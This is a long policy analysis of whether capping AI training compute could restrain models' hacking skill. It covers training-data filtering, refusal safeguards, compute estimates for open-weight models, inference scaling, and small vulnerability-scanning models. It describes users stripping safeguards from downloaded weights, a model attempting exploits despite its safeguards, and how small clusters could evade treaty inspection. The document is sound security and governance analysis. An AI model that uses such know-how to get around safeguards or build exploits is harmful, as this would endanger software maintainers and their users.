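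Both releases followed a Chinese government proposal to ban the export of offensive AI tools, so the companies had a reason to advertise restraint. Ding and Anderson quote Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety firm Fangcun AI, who called removing offensive material "a good balance between cost and effectiveness" but added that no existing method can completely eliminate the risk. They also report that Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights, which at least keeps users from modifying the full version.

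### Reducing the skill during training

Anthropic tried something less drastic with Claude Opus 4.7, which it released a week after announcing Mythos Preview. It said it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities during training, meaning that it tried to lower them while the others rose, but it did not explain the method. The model was clearly better than Opus 4.6 at software engineering, especially on the hardest tasks, but thezvi judged in *Opus 4.7 Part 1* that its cyber ability was similar. Its score fell from 73.8 to 73.1 per cent on CyberGym, where a model must produce an input that crashes a program.

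This result is encouraging, since a model that gets better at programming would normally get better at hacking too. But the 0.7-point difference is only about ten of the test's 1,507 tasks. *Section 3*, an online summary of Anthropic's cyber results, reports that the company had earlier given Opus 4.6 a score of 67 per cent on the same test, so a change in how Anthropic ran or scored the test shifted the result by about ten times as much. No score has been published for Opus 4.7 without the reduction, so we can't tell whether the reduction cancelled a large gain or there was little gain to cancel.

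Without its safeguards, the next release, Opus 4.8, was somewhat more capable than Opus 4.7 on most of Anthropic's cyber tests. A developer would therefore probably have to suppress the skill again in every new model. The result doesn't prove that further training undid the earlier reduction, because Opus 4.8 may have come from a different training process, and Anthropic may not have tried to reduce the skill again.

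Unlearning is a more targeted alternative. The developer trains a finished model further to make it worse on chosen material, such as exploit techniques, while still rewarding good answers on everything else. In the FreeBSD case, a developer might remove the model's knowledge of how to chain six messages into an attack. But if the training also removed the ability to notice that 400 bytes will not fit into 96, the model could no longer find or repair the flaw.

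### Refusal, and teaching the skill again

Refusal training teaches a model to decline certain requests but doesn't remove its ability to carry them out. Companies often add a separate program that blocks dangerous requests before the model answers. With these safeguards on, Opus 4.8 performed about as well as Opus 4.7 on Anthropic's cyber tests. It did better only when the testers switched them off. UK AISI and CAISI also disabled the safeguards on American models to measure what the models could do.

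Safeguards can be more selective than a training filter because they can respond to what the user is doing. Opus 5's safeguards let any user search source code for flaws but block the same search in compiled programs, because attackers are more likely to have the compiled program than its source. But attackers can read open-source code as easily as its maintainers can, so this distinction does little to protect open-source projects.

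Refusal offers almost no protection in open-weight models. Forkast notes that users can quickly remove safeguards from a model they have downloaded. They may not need to with Kimi K3, whose safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or network attacks when UK AISI and CAISI asked it to.

A filtered model such as K3.1 Pro should be harder to misuse, because an attacker has to supply the knowledge and practice missing from its training. But it still programs very well, which gives the attacker a large head start. It can also read a million tokens at a time, so an attacker could give it several books on exploitation at once. Anyone with the weights can also train it further. By the formula given at the start, training a model of DeepSeek-V3's size on a billion tokens of security material would take 6 × (37 × 10^9) × 10^9 = 2.2 × 10^20 FLOP. That is about 1/450 of the compute Scher and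 colleagues would allow for further training of an existing model. If a billion tokens were enough to restore the skill, their treaty would not prevent this.

Moonshot's comparison, as reported, tested K3.1 Pro only as the company built it. A better test would give the weights to a skilled team with a modest budget, let them try to teach the model hacking, and then measure its hacking and coding skills again. A government that wants to rely on filtering should ask for that result before treating a published model as harmless.

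### How close a cyber cap comes to a general cap

States could not hold back AI models' skill at finding software flaws for long without holding back their programming too, so a cap based on that skill would be nearly a cap on general capability. A model that programs well enough to repair unfamiliar software can also find flaws in it. If Anthropic's account is accurate, Opus 5 roughly matched Mythos 5 at finding flaws without special training.

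Skill at writing exploits is easier to separate from coding skill. Opus 5 and Kimi K3 were both strong programmers but comparatively weak at exploits, and Moonshot's filter shows that a developer can widen the gap somewhat. A rule about what goes into training might therefore delay hacking skill while restricting other progress less than a compute cap would, mainly for models whose weights stay on the developer's servers. A compute cap would forbid both Opus 5 and Mythos 5 if both exceeded the limit, however differently they perform as attackers. Anyone who supports a cap because of hacking should therefore expect it to limit most of the skills that larger training runs improve.

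## How much training compute would the cap have to allow or forbid?

Companies don't publish the training compute of their strongest closed models, so it is hard to say how much compute a given level of hacking skill requires. Developers of open-weight models usually publish enough to estimate the figure, and AISI has compared two open-weight models with closed ones on hacking tests. The comparison suggests that about 10^25 FLOP of training is enough to give a model much of the hacking skill that the best closed models had at the start of 2026.

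### Two open models on the compute scale

DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), gives the parameter and token counts needed to estimate training compute. The larger model, V4-Pro, uses 49 billion parameters per token and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, so its pre-training took about 6 × (49 × 10^9) × (33 × 10^12) = 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP. The smaller model, V4-Flash, uses 13 billion parameters per token and was trained on 32 trillion tokens, which took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly less than DeepSeek-V3.

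The estimate for GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, is less certain. *GLM-5* (2026) lists 40 billion active parameters for the original GLM-5, and GLM-5.2 is the same size. But Z.ai's *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5* gives a token count only for GLM-5. That count is 28.5 trillion, which implies about 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP. GLM-5.2 presumably builds on the same pre-training, since NVIDIA's *GLM-5.2-FP8 Overview* describes it as a development of GLM-5.1. The amount of compute Z.ai added is unknown, because *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* lists the data and methods specific to GLM-5.2 as undisclosed.

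These figures also leave out post-training. DeepSeek trained separate specialist models in fields such as mathematics and coding, partly by reinforcement learning, and then trained a single model to imitate them. If post-training added 50% to these figures, V4-Pro would total about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP and GLM-5.2 about 1.0 × 10^25.

In July 2026 AISI published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compares open-weight models with closed ones. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short exercises, such as exploiting a website or working out what a compiled program does. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, the best models released four months before it. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On The Last Ones, the simulated company network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven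 months older than GLM-5.2.

AISI concludes that open models trail the frontier by 4 to 7 months on cyber, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The new range slightly understates V4-Pro's lag. On The Last Ones, a network test, V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and was already behind the frontier then. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than exercises.

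The two open models' hacking ability also doesn't match their training compute. V4-Pro took about 40 per cent more pre-training compute than GLM-5 but did worse than GLM-5.2 on both kinds of test. Unless Z.ai's later training made up the difference in compute, a cap set between the two models would have forbidden V4-Pro and allowed GLM-5.2, even though GLM-5.2 is better at hacking.

### Why this is only an upper bound

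If Z.ai reached this level of skill with about 10^25 FLOP, that much compute is enough, and another developer might need much less. Z.ai was building a general model rather than one specialized for hacking, and its data and methods were probably not the best possible. AISI also made no special effort to get the most out of the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

The bound may depend on distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. The White House accused Moonshot of doing this for Kimi K3. The formula doesn't count the compute used to train the stronger model. If Z.ai used distillation too, 10^25 FLOP is enough only for developers who have access to a stronger model's answers. They would probably still have that access under a treaty that leaves existing models in use.

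The bound also applies only to the level of skill models had in early 2026. Mythos Preview and the Astra models are much better attackers than Opus 4.6 and may have needed far more compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says the largest training runs have probably exceeded 10^26 FLOP and the compute behind such models has grown about fivefold a year. Another year of growth at that rate would raise 10^26 FLOP to 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The calculations below use the higher figure for a model in the class of Mythos Preview and the Astra models, but it is an assumption and could easily be wrong by a factor of several.

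### Which models each ceiling would have barred

The table compares these estimates with the three ceilings in the published proposals. The figure for gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Cap of 10^24 | Cap of 10^25 | Cap of 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 2.5 × 10^24 | barred | allowed | allowed |
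| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | barred | allowed | allowed |
| gpt-oss-120B | 5 × 10^24 | barred | allowed | allowed |
| GLM-5 | 6.8 × 10^24 | barred | allowed | allowed |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 9.7 × 10^24 | barred | borderline | allowed |
| Stand-in for the strongest closed models | 5 × 10^26 | barred | barred | allowed |

A cap of 10^27 would not reduce the hacking skill that models already have. It would allow a training run twice as large as the stand-in, and would restrict developers only when they tried to go well beyond today's models. If their largest runs kept growing fivefold a year, they would reach the cap about five months after reaching 5 × 10^26.

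A cap of 10^25 FLOP would separate the closed frontier from most open-weight models. V4-Pro's pre-training falls only 3 per cent below that cap, so if the treaty also counted post-training, more than about 3 × 10^23 FLOP of it would have made the model illegal. The cap would have allowed V4-Flash, which belongs to the model family that the FBI found most often in attackers' copies of ARTEX.

Only 10^24 would have barred every model in the table, but it would also have barred a great many models that nobody considers dangerous.

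### How long a cap would hold

Better algorithms and better data steadily reduce the compute that a given capability requires. If the capability needs C today and the requirement falls by a factor a each year, it needs C / a^t after t years. A cap K stops working when the requirement has fallen to K, which happens after

t = ln(C / K) / ln(a) years

If C is 5 × 10^26, the training compute needed for the capability has to fall 50-fold before anyone can reach it under a cap of 10^25, and 500-fold under a cap of 10^24.

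| Yearly reduction in compute needed | A cap of 10^25 holds for | A cap of 10^24 holds for |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.6 years | 5.7 years |
| 6-fold | 2.2 years | 3.5 years |
| 10-fold | 1.7 years | 2.7 years |
| 20-fold | 1.3 years | 2.1 years |

Lowering the cap tenfold makes it last only one to two years longer, because how long a cap lasts depends on the logarithm of its size. The speed of progress matters just as much, and researchers disagree widely about it.

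Scher and colleagues assume that the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold a year, based on a 2024 study of pre-training between 2012 and 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects other estimates near that figure, including a guess of about fourfold by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. The *International AI Safety Report* gives a range of two- to sixfold.

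Estimates of algorithmic progress tend to be higher when they use newer models. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses models from 2023 to 2025 to measure how fast the lowest compute used to reach a given capability score has fallen. The median fall across capability levels is 16-fold a year, and a weighted average is 60-fold, though the weights were chosen by judgement. The paper forecasts a fall of about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a guess of about tenfold a year, with an interval from 2 to 50, and cautions that the guess could change from day to day.

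The data behind all of these estimates are poor. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated the reduction in required compute directly from individual models and got results from twofold to 400-fold a year, with a median near tenfold. The paper describes this method as quite unreliable. Developers may also train towards the tests, which would make progress look faster than it is. These estimates use general tests, so the compute needed for hacking may be falling at a different rate.

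Still, MIRI's question is the right one for a cap, because a treaty has to constrain even the most efficient developer, who can also learn from whoever reached the capability first. Planning on a threefold rate seems unwise when recent estimates that include post-training are several times higher.

The starting figure C may also be too high. Suppose Opus 4.6 took 10^26 FLOP to train. GLM-5.2 matched it on short exercises four months later with perhaps a tenth of that compute. If algorithmic progress alone explained the difference, the compute required would be falling a thousandfold a year. More likely, Anthropic used much more compute than the skill required, Z.ai learned from stronger models, or Opus 4.6 took less compute than supposed. If the strongest models' skill requires only a tenth of C, a cap of 10^25 FLOP would last 1.5 years if the compute required falls threefold a year, and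 under 11 months if it falls sixfold.

Negotiations would use up some of that time. MIRI's team imagines its agreement taking effect roughly one to two years after drafting. If the requirement falls sixfold a year, a cap of 10^25 would last 2.2 years, and a two-year delay would use up nearly all of that.

### Lowering the cap, or restricting research

States could lower the cap each year as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency triples each year, a cap of 10^25 FLOP would have to fall to 10^24 in about two years. But smaller training runs need fewer chips, which are harder for inspectors to find. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably spot a data centre with the equivalent of 10,000 H100 chips, because its cooling equipment is unusually large for the building. A data centre with 1,000 chips can use the kind of air-cooled units found on hospitals and supermarkets,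 and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container.

By MIRI's figure, 16 chips would take two years to do 10^24 FLOP of training. At that rate, 1,000 chips would take about 12 days, and the container would take about four months. Reaching a cap of 10^25 FLOP would take the container more than three years. Lowering the cap therefore helps in theory, but it soon forbids training runs that inspectors are unlikely to find.

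The alternative is to slow the progress itself. Scher and colleagues would restrict research that makes general AI models more capable. They would also require monitored training runs to use only approved methods, such as those on a whitelist, so that a new algorithm would be evidence of forbidden research. If the restrictions cut the yearly reduction from threefold to 1.5-fold, a cap of 10^25 would last nearly ten years instead of 3.6.

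A single discovery could still undo much of this. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. The slower ordinary progress is, the more a leak or secret breakthrough would shorten the cap's life. A discovery as large as the transformer would shorten it by about 1.8 years if ordinary progress cut the compute needed threefold a year, and by nearly five years if the rate were 1.5-fold.

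Enforcement would depend on monitoring researchers. The drafters think only thousands or tens of thousands have the relevant skills, and they propose interviews and whistleblower protections. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, notes that states unwilling to open military data centres to inspectors may be equally unwilling to open classified research programmes. He adds that controls on human researchers would be far less effective if AI systems could do the research themselves.

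A treaty aimed at hacking would also need wider research limits than a treaty against superintelligence. A better set of practice exercises for writing exploits might greatly reduce the compute needed for hacking while adding little to general capability. A treaty that banned only research on general capability would allow this work. A ban on it would cover some academic security research, and it can be hard to tell whether a programme that claims to be defensive really is.

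A cap might slow algorithmic progress even without a ban on research. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 could come from adopting the transformer and better balancing model size with the amount of training data, two changes whose benefits grow with scale. In its experiments, as Epoch AI describes them, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. If training runs stopped growing, gains of this kind would stop too.

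This result is encouraging for supporters of a cap, but the experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP, and the paper extrapolates from them to 10^23. They also leave out better data and post-training. Epoch AI's author points out that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which suggests that much of the improvement came from better data. A cap would not stop data from improving, and stronger existing models could go on producing training data for smaller ones.

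### More skill from a permitted model

A cap can also fail without any new discovery if developers and users get more out of an existing model. Z.ai raised its score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, from 62 per cent with GLM-5.1 to 81 per cent with GLM-5.2, a model of the same size. SemiAnalysis reports that GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, so its gains came only from later training, and that one independent index placed GLM-5.3 level with Kimi K3 in August.

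Z.ai has not said how much compute this later training took, so it is unclear whether the draft by Scher and colleagues would have allowed it. For a model with 40 billion active parameters, the draft's limit of 10^23 FLOP for such training is enough for about 420 billion tokens, more than 400 times the billion-token security course considered earlier. A cap that counted all of a model's training would be stricter, but it would still leave a model well below the cap room for more training.

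Users can also get more skill from a model without further training by letting it work for longer. AISI and Irregular tested this by raising the token limits on their own exercises. According to *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, increasing the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens let models solve about a further 8 per cent of AISI's exercises. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. A run at the full budget cost about $10 on average.

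McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, found that all ten models they examined on 71 such exercises were still improving at 50 million tokens. The evaluators told each model whether it had succeeded, but gave no hints about partial progress. Attackers often get similar feedback, such as whether a stolen password works.

These gains are large compared with the progress a cap is supposed to stop. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that, at an 80 per cent success rate, frontier models can complete tasks that take an expert about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens, and about 14 hours with 50 million. At the pace AISI had measured by February 2026, with task length doubling every 4.7 months, new models would take about 13 months to make the same gain. No model finished The Last Ones on fewer than 30 million tokens,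 so a government that tested models with a smaller budget could have concluded that none of them could finish it.

Running V4-Pro for 50 million tokens takes about 5 × 10^18 FLOP, which is tiny by the standards of training, as was the computation in the ARTEX intrusion. This danger apparently does not require the large clusters that inspectors already monitor. Barnett suggests that dangerous amounts of running time may be feasible only on those clusters if they need a lot of compute, which may be true of some other dangers. AISI estimates that, at advertised prices, a 100-million-token attempt on The Last Ones costs $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro.

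A better scaffold helps the model use a large budget. AISI's scaffold lets a model replace its earlier work with a summary when its memory fills up, so it can continue past its usual limit. AISI can't say exactly how much of the improvement comes from the scaffold and how much from the model, but neither would breach a cap on training.

But extra time doesn't turn a weak model into a strong one. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models generally gain more from large budgets, mainly because they can solve harder tasks. On The Last Ones, Sonnet 4.5 stopped improving well short of the goal, and GLM-5.2 also stalled. A cap would still limit attackers, because the permitted models would benefit less from extra time than the models it had prevented. Anyone estimating how good attackers could become under a cap should test the permitted models with the largest budget a criminal could afford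 and the best available scaffold.

### Models already released

A cap on training compute can't undo the release of models such as GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro. Barnett estimates that the files of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive, and argues that even a government that had deleted every copy of a dangerous model might be unable to prove it. To control the use of a frontier model, states would have to monitor very small clusters, because a few chips are enough to run a model that developers may have needed 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train.

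A cap could still delay when anyone can download a model as capable as Mythos Preview or GPT-6 Astra. If open-weight models stayed 4 to 7 months behind, they would match Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, between August and November 2026. They would match Astra, released in September, between January and April 2027. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the recent jumps. Kimi K3 failed all 41 exploit tasks in July, which suggests that open models may take longer to catch up at writing exploits.

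Under a cap of 10^25, open-weight developers would instead have to reach that level with a fiftieth of the assumed compute. That would take 2.2 to 3.6 years at the slower rates of progress and 1.3 to 1.7 years at the faster ones. The cap could therefore delay an open-weight model of that level by one to three years if it took effect before anyone published one, and by less if the strongest models needed less compute than assumed. A cap of 10^27 would cause no delay, because a developer could train a model of Astra's class within the limit and publish it.

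## Would small, specialised security models escape the cap?

A developer could try to stay under a compute cap by training a small model for security work alone. Such training can use less than a thousandth of the compute that the lowest proposed ceiling allows. The danger posed by the resulting model is much less clear. Small models have found real flaws in widely used software, usually with a lot of help, but there is little evidence that they can turn difficult flaws into working exploits or break into a defended network.

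### One function at a time

The best-known evidence comes from AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding and repairing software flaws. In April 2026, soon after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, AISLE's founder, Stanislav Fort, described testing small, cheap models on some of the flaws Anthropic had publicised in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. One was the FreeBSD flaw that lets incoming data overrun a block of memory. Fort cut the faulty function out of its file and explained that it handles login data from the network and that the sender supplies the length. He then asked each model, in a single request and without tools, to look for security flaws.

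All eight models found the overflow. The smallest, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20b, has 20 billion parameters but uses 3.6 billion for each token. It correctly calculated that 96 bytes were left and that a sender could write up to 304 bytes too many.

A model that calls all code vulnerable would also score eight out of eight. Chase Brower, a user of the social network X, gave GPT-OSS-20b the repaired function, and it still reported a vulnerability. Fort called this a fair test and ran the repaired function through seven models, six of them three times and one once. They raised a false alarm in 13 of the 19 runs. Their most common argument was that an attacker could get past the new check with a negative length, but FreeBSD stores the length as a number that can't be negative. Fort replied that the software around the model has to catch such errors, which is why he thinks the whole system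 matters more than the model.

The models did worse on a subtler flaw in the related operating system OpenBSD. The flaw depends on how the code compares very large numbers. Fort's prompt hinted at this, but only GPT-OSS-120b, with 5.1 billion active parameters, explained the whole flaw. Qwen3 32B had identified the FreeBSD flaw as critical but described the OpenBSD code as robust.

### Searching whole files

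Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) describes a harder test. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, gave five models the entire file and asked each eight times to find the FreeBSD vulnerability. The models were Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3.6-plus. None of the 40 attempts produced a fully correct account of the flaw. GPT-5.4 was partly right twice. Opus 4.6 named the right function seven times, but only after reporting a different bug.

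Semgrep's marking was strict. Given only the faulty function, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 identified the flaw and part of its mechanism every time, but did not get full marks, which required details of the 304-byte overflow. The models still did much better with the function than with the whole file, which suggests that AISLE had done a good part of the work of finding the flaw by choosing the function. Semgrep did not test the smallest models.

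In *System Over Model*, Fort answered the objection that the models in his first test had not had to do the searching themselves. He built a simple scanner called nano-analyzer, which reads every file in a code base without being told where to look. For each file, a model first writes a short briefing on where outside data enters and which blocks of memory have a fixed size. It then uses the briefing to look for flaws. The scanner has a model check each reported flaw several times, searching the rest of the code for anything that rules it out.

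Three open-weight models took both of Fort's tests on the FreeBSD flaw:

| Model | Flaw found, function only | False alarm after repair, function only | Flaw found, scanner on whole file | False alarm after repair, scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

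The scanner stopped GPT-OSS-20b's false alarms about this flaw, but the model also missed the real flaw in one of three runs. Three runs are too few to estimate its detection rate reliably. Still, an attacker can repeat a cheap search, and a model with a two-in-three chance of finding a flaw in each run has about a 96 per cent chance of finding it at least once in three independent runs.

Small models succeeded on a whole file where Semgrep's larger ones had struggled. Fort had written the scanner's prompts for memory errors, which probably helped. He also seems to have counted the flaw wherever it appeared among the findings, whereas Semgrep required it to come first.

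Fort then used GPT-5.4-nano, at the time OpenAI's smallest and cheapest model, to scan the whole FreeBSD kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel has about 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines of code. The scan took ten hours, and all his experiments that weekend cost less than $100. Hundreds of findings passed the automatic checks, and AISLE reviewed the 30 to 40 highest-ranked ones with help from coding assistants. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed a bug in the same part of the code as the earlier flaw. The scan also found a memory error about 26 years old, although FreeBSD's security team had not yet decided how serious it was. GPT-OSS-20b later found the same error in all three of its scans of that file.

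This is good evidence that a cheap model can discover flaws without being told where to look, but weaker evidence that a model trained under a cap could do the same. GPT-5.4-nano is a closed model whose training compute is unknown, and stronger assistants may have done much of the sorting of real flaws from false reports. That sorting matters because serious flaws are rare. Suppose 50 of the 35,000 files contain one, and a scanner catches two-thirds of them but also flags 1 per cent of the sound files. It would report about 33 real flaws and 350 false ones, so more than nine in ten reports would be wrong.

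Fort has also told critics that AISLE's full commercial system found six vulnerabilities in curl after Mythos Preview had scanned it. But AISLE has used a range of models in its security work, including Anthropic's, so the curl result does not show what small models can do.

### From a flaw to an attack

None of these tests required a model to build an exploit or break into a network. Fort did ask seven models how they would exploit the FreeBSD flaw, after telling them which protections were missing, and they gave plausible answers. He then pointed out that the full attack would not fit into the space available. None of the models proposed splitting it across several messages, as Mythos Preview had done, but several suggested other ways round the limit, such as a shorter attack or one that loads the rest of its code in a second step. Fort did not run any of the attacks the models proposed.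 He thinks models like Mythos Preview may have their real lead in this kind of invention, though he expects the gap to narrow if small models can use tools.

In *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks*, García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026) tested small models that had access to tools. They ran 12 configurations of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models, all of which fit on a single graphics card, on ten CyberGym tasks. Each task requires the model to crash a program through a known flaw. The smallest model, with 4 billion parameters, succeeded in 14 of 30 runs. The best configurations succeeded in 21, and one of these used only 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters for each token.

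In almost all the runs that García-Carrasco and colleagues examined, including the failures, the model correctly identified the function and what was wrong with it. The failures came when it tried to turn that diagnosis into a working input, and even an input that crashes the program is only the start of an exploit. These results fit the earlier comparison between repairing and exploiting a flaw, in which small differences in reliability add up over a long series of steps.

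Below a certain size, models also seem to be of little use to an attacker. Hortea, Romano and colleagues (2026) found in *From Billion-Scale to Million-Scale Language Models* that off-the-shelf models with fewer than 300 million parameters failed at two simple malicious coding tasks, while one with 1.5 billion could succeed with detailed guidance.

### Training for security, and help from larger models

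Most of the models above had no special security training, so a specialised model of the same size might do better. García-Carrasco and colleagues describe an earlier study in which Rigaki and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to attack simulated networks, and it performed about as well on those tasks as much larger commercial models. *Look Here, Then Decide* (De Wachter, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) mentions CT0-Micro, a security model of roughly 4 billion parameters that solved 21.1 per cent of the subtasks in Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, compared with 7.6 per cent for the model it was built from. These results are the most worrying for a cap because they suggest that specialised training can raise offensive skill a lot without a bigger model. But they don't show how well such a model would perform against a network like Zero Energy.

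There is more research on specialised models for finding flaws, but its results are mixed. *Distilling Lightweight Language Models for C/C++ Vulnerabilities* (2025) reports that distillation and further training made small models significantly better at detecting flaws in real software. In *Llama-based source code vulnerability detection* (2025), a model given only instructions tended to call most code vulnerable. Adding random examples to the prompt made it better at recognising safe code, but not necessarily at recognising flaws.

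Two other studies do not test whether models can discover flaws. *Making Small Code LLMs More Efficient for Secure Code Review* (2026) improved how three small models explained flaws, but the prompts already contained the verdict and the evidence. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026) used reinforcement learning to make a 7-billion-parameter model write safer code, and it substantially outperformed a specialised model twice its size. This skill is useful for defence, but it involves avoiding flaws in new code rather than finding them in someone else's.

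De Wachter and colleagues show how much a weak model can contribute when other software does the searching. They used Intern-Decision-4B, an open-weight model trained to answer set questions with a score. A vulnerable function outscored an unrelated harmless one about 73 per cent of the time, but it outscored a randomly chosen repaired one only 56 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 50 per cent. When they matched each vulnerable function with its own repaired version, the vulnerable one scored higher in only 30 of 71 pairs and tied in 16. In one case, the repair changed a single term in the code and moved the score only from 0.307 to 0.294.

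Ordinary programs therefore chose where to look. Some searched a project's history for repairs that programmers had made in one place but forgotten in a similar one. The model only ranked the suspicious functions so that reviewers could start with the most promising. The search covered more than 4,000 projects on three desktop machines costing $4,000 to $7,000 each, and it led to 187 confirmed memory errors. Outsiders can't check these errors yet, because De Wachter and colleagues are withholding the projects' names until maintainers have repaired the flaws.

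The model's own contribution seems to have been modest. In a test on 75 published flaws, the system ranked the faulty function among a project's top 25 candidates in 16 cases, compared with about 11 expected if the same candidates were ordered randomly. Stronger coding agents and human reviewers verified the findings from the main search, and De Wachter and colleagues did not measure the cost of that verification. They have shown that a search can be cheap, but not that a small model can run the whole process.

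The systems in the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest organised by DARPA, the US military's research agency, also combined language models with ordinary security tools. According to García-Carrasco and colleagues, one system found 28 flaws, six of them previously unknown, and repaired 14 without human help. De Wachter and colleagues describe another, RoboDuck, in which a language model judged how likely each suspected flaw was to be real and passed only the top fifth to a more expensive agent. García-Carrasco and colleagues note that most research of this kind uses frontier models through hosted services. The contest is therefore better evidence for the value of a good scaffold than for the value of small models.

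A specialised model can also be very large. De Wachter and colleagues cite an OpenAI run in which a frontier model specialised for cyber security found 948 flaws in the Linux kernel that let an ordinary user take full control of a machine. The run cost about $1.2 million. OpenAI required a working exploit for each finding, whereas De Wachter and colleagues required only a reproducible crash. A cap could prevent a larger successor to OpenAI's model.

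Small models often depend on larger ones at some stage. Fort's kernel scan used coding assistants for review, and De Wachter and colleagues relied on stronger agents to confirm findings, although Fort's first test and the CyberGym runs used no frontier model to help the small ones. Distilled models need a stronger model to produce their training data, though not necessarily one at the frontier. A cap could therefore hold back small models indirectly, by denying their developers better models for producing training data and reviewing findings. The effect would be limited if developers could keep using existing models for these tasks.

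### How much compute a specialist needs

Suppose a developer takes a model with 3.6 billion active parameters, the same as GPT-OSS-20b, and trains it further on 10 billion tokens of security material. By the usual formula this takes

6 × (3.6 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^9) = 2.2 × 10^20 FLOP

That is about 1/46 of the level at which Scher and colleagues would start monitoring training runs, 1/460 of their limit for further training of an existing model, and 1/4,600 of their limit for new models. Under a cap of 10^27, the developer could repeat the run more than four million times.

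Reinforcement learning would take more compute, because the model has to produce many attempts and learn from the results. If it took a hundred times as much, the total would be 2.2 × 10^22 FLOP. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would still allow this run, but inspectors would monitor it. The same applies to training a model of this size from scratch on 10 trillion tokens, which takes about 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP. The treaty's technical body could pause either run if hacking skill counted as grounds for a pause.

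There is no good measurement of how much hacking skill such training can add. Ten billion tokens might turn a small model into a competent attacker, or only teach it to recognise common mistakes. AISI could find out by testing the best specialised small models on The Last Ones and Zero Energy, with a large token budget and a good scaffold. If they failed badly, a cap meant to prevent intrusion would have a better chance of working. A cap meant to prevent the discovery of flaws already has a serious gap, since small models can find some flaws when a scaffold directs them.

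### Lowering the cap to catch small models

To forbid the tuning run above, states would need a cap of about 10^20 FLOP, a ten-thousandth of the lowest proposed ceiling. A single H100 chip running at full speed can do that many operations in a little over a day. Such a cap would also stop a university from training a one-billion-parameter model on more than about 17 billion tokens.

Inspectors would find such a rule very hard to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of satellite detection at 10,000 H100 chips, or about 10 megawatts. They base this on an image classifier that found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which used 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. They acknowledge that this is a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. But the tuning run needs far less computing power than a detectable site has, since a site with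 10,000 chips could finish it in about 22 seconds.

Electricity records don't reliably reveal small clusters. A hundred chips use about 0.1 megawatts, and Koopmanschap and Barten note that millions of ordinary commercial customers have loads of that size. Deliberate concealment makes detection harder, and Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Of the 20.2 million advanced AI chips produced, researchers have traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest, but around a million would remain unaccounted for, enough for more than 60,000 clusters of 16 chips.

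They are more optimistic about other kinds of enforcement. Only a few companies can make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could track each new chip from the factory to a monitored site, even under a lower cap. However, their analysis leaves out consumer graphics cards, and they expect technical progress to let developers do more training on such hardware. De Wachter and colleagues have already run their 4-billion-parameter model on a gaming PC, although running a model takes much less memory than training it.

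MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) examines a related way to evade a cap: training a large model across thousands of small clusters connected over the internet. The treaty draft required owners to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, so smaller clusters could have gone unregistered. MIRI proposes also requiring registration of any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory, the amount in 16 H100s. It estimates from simulations that this nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and requires five times as many sites.

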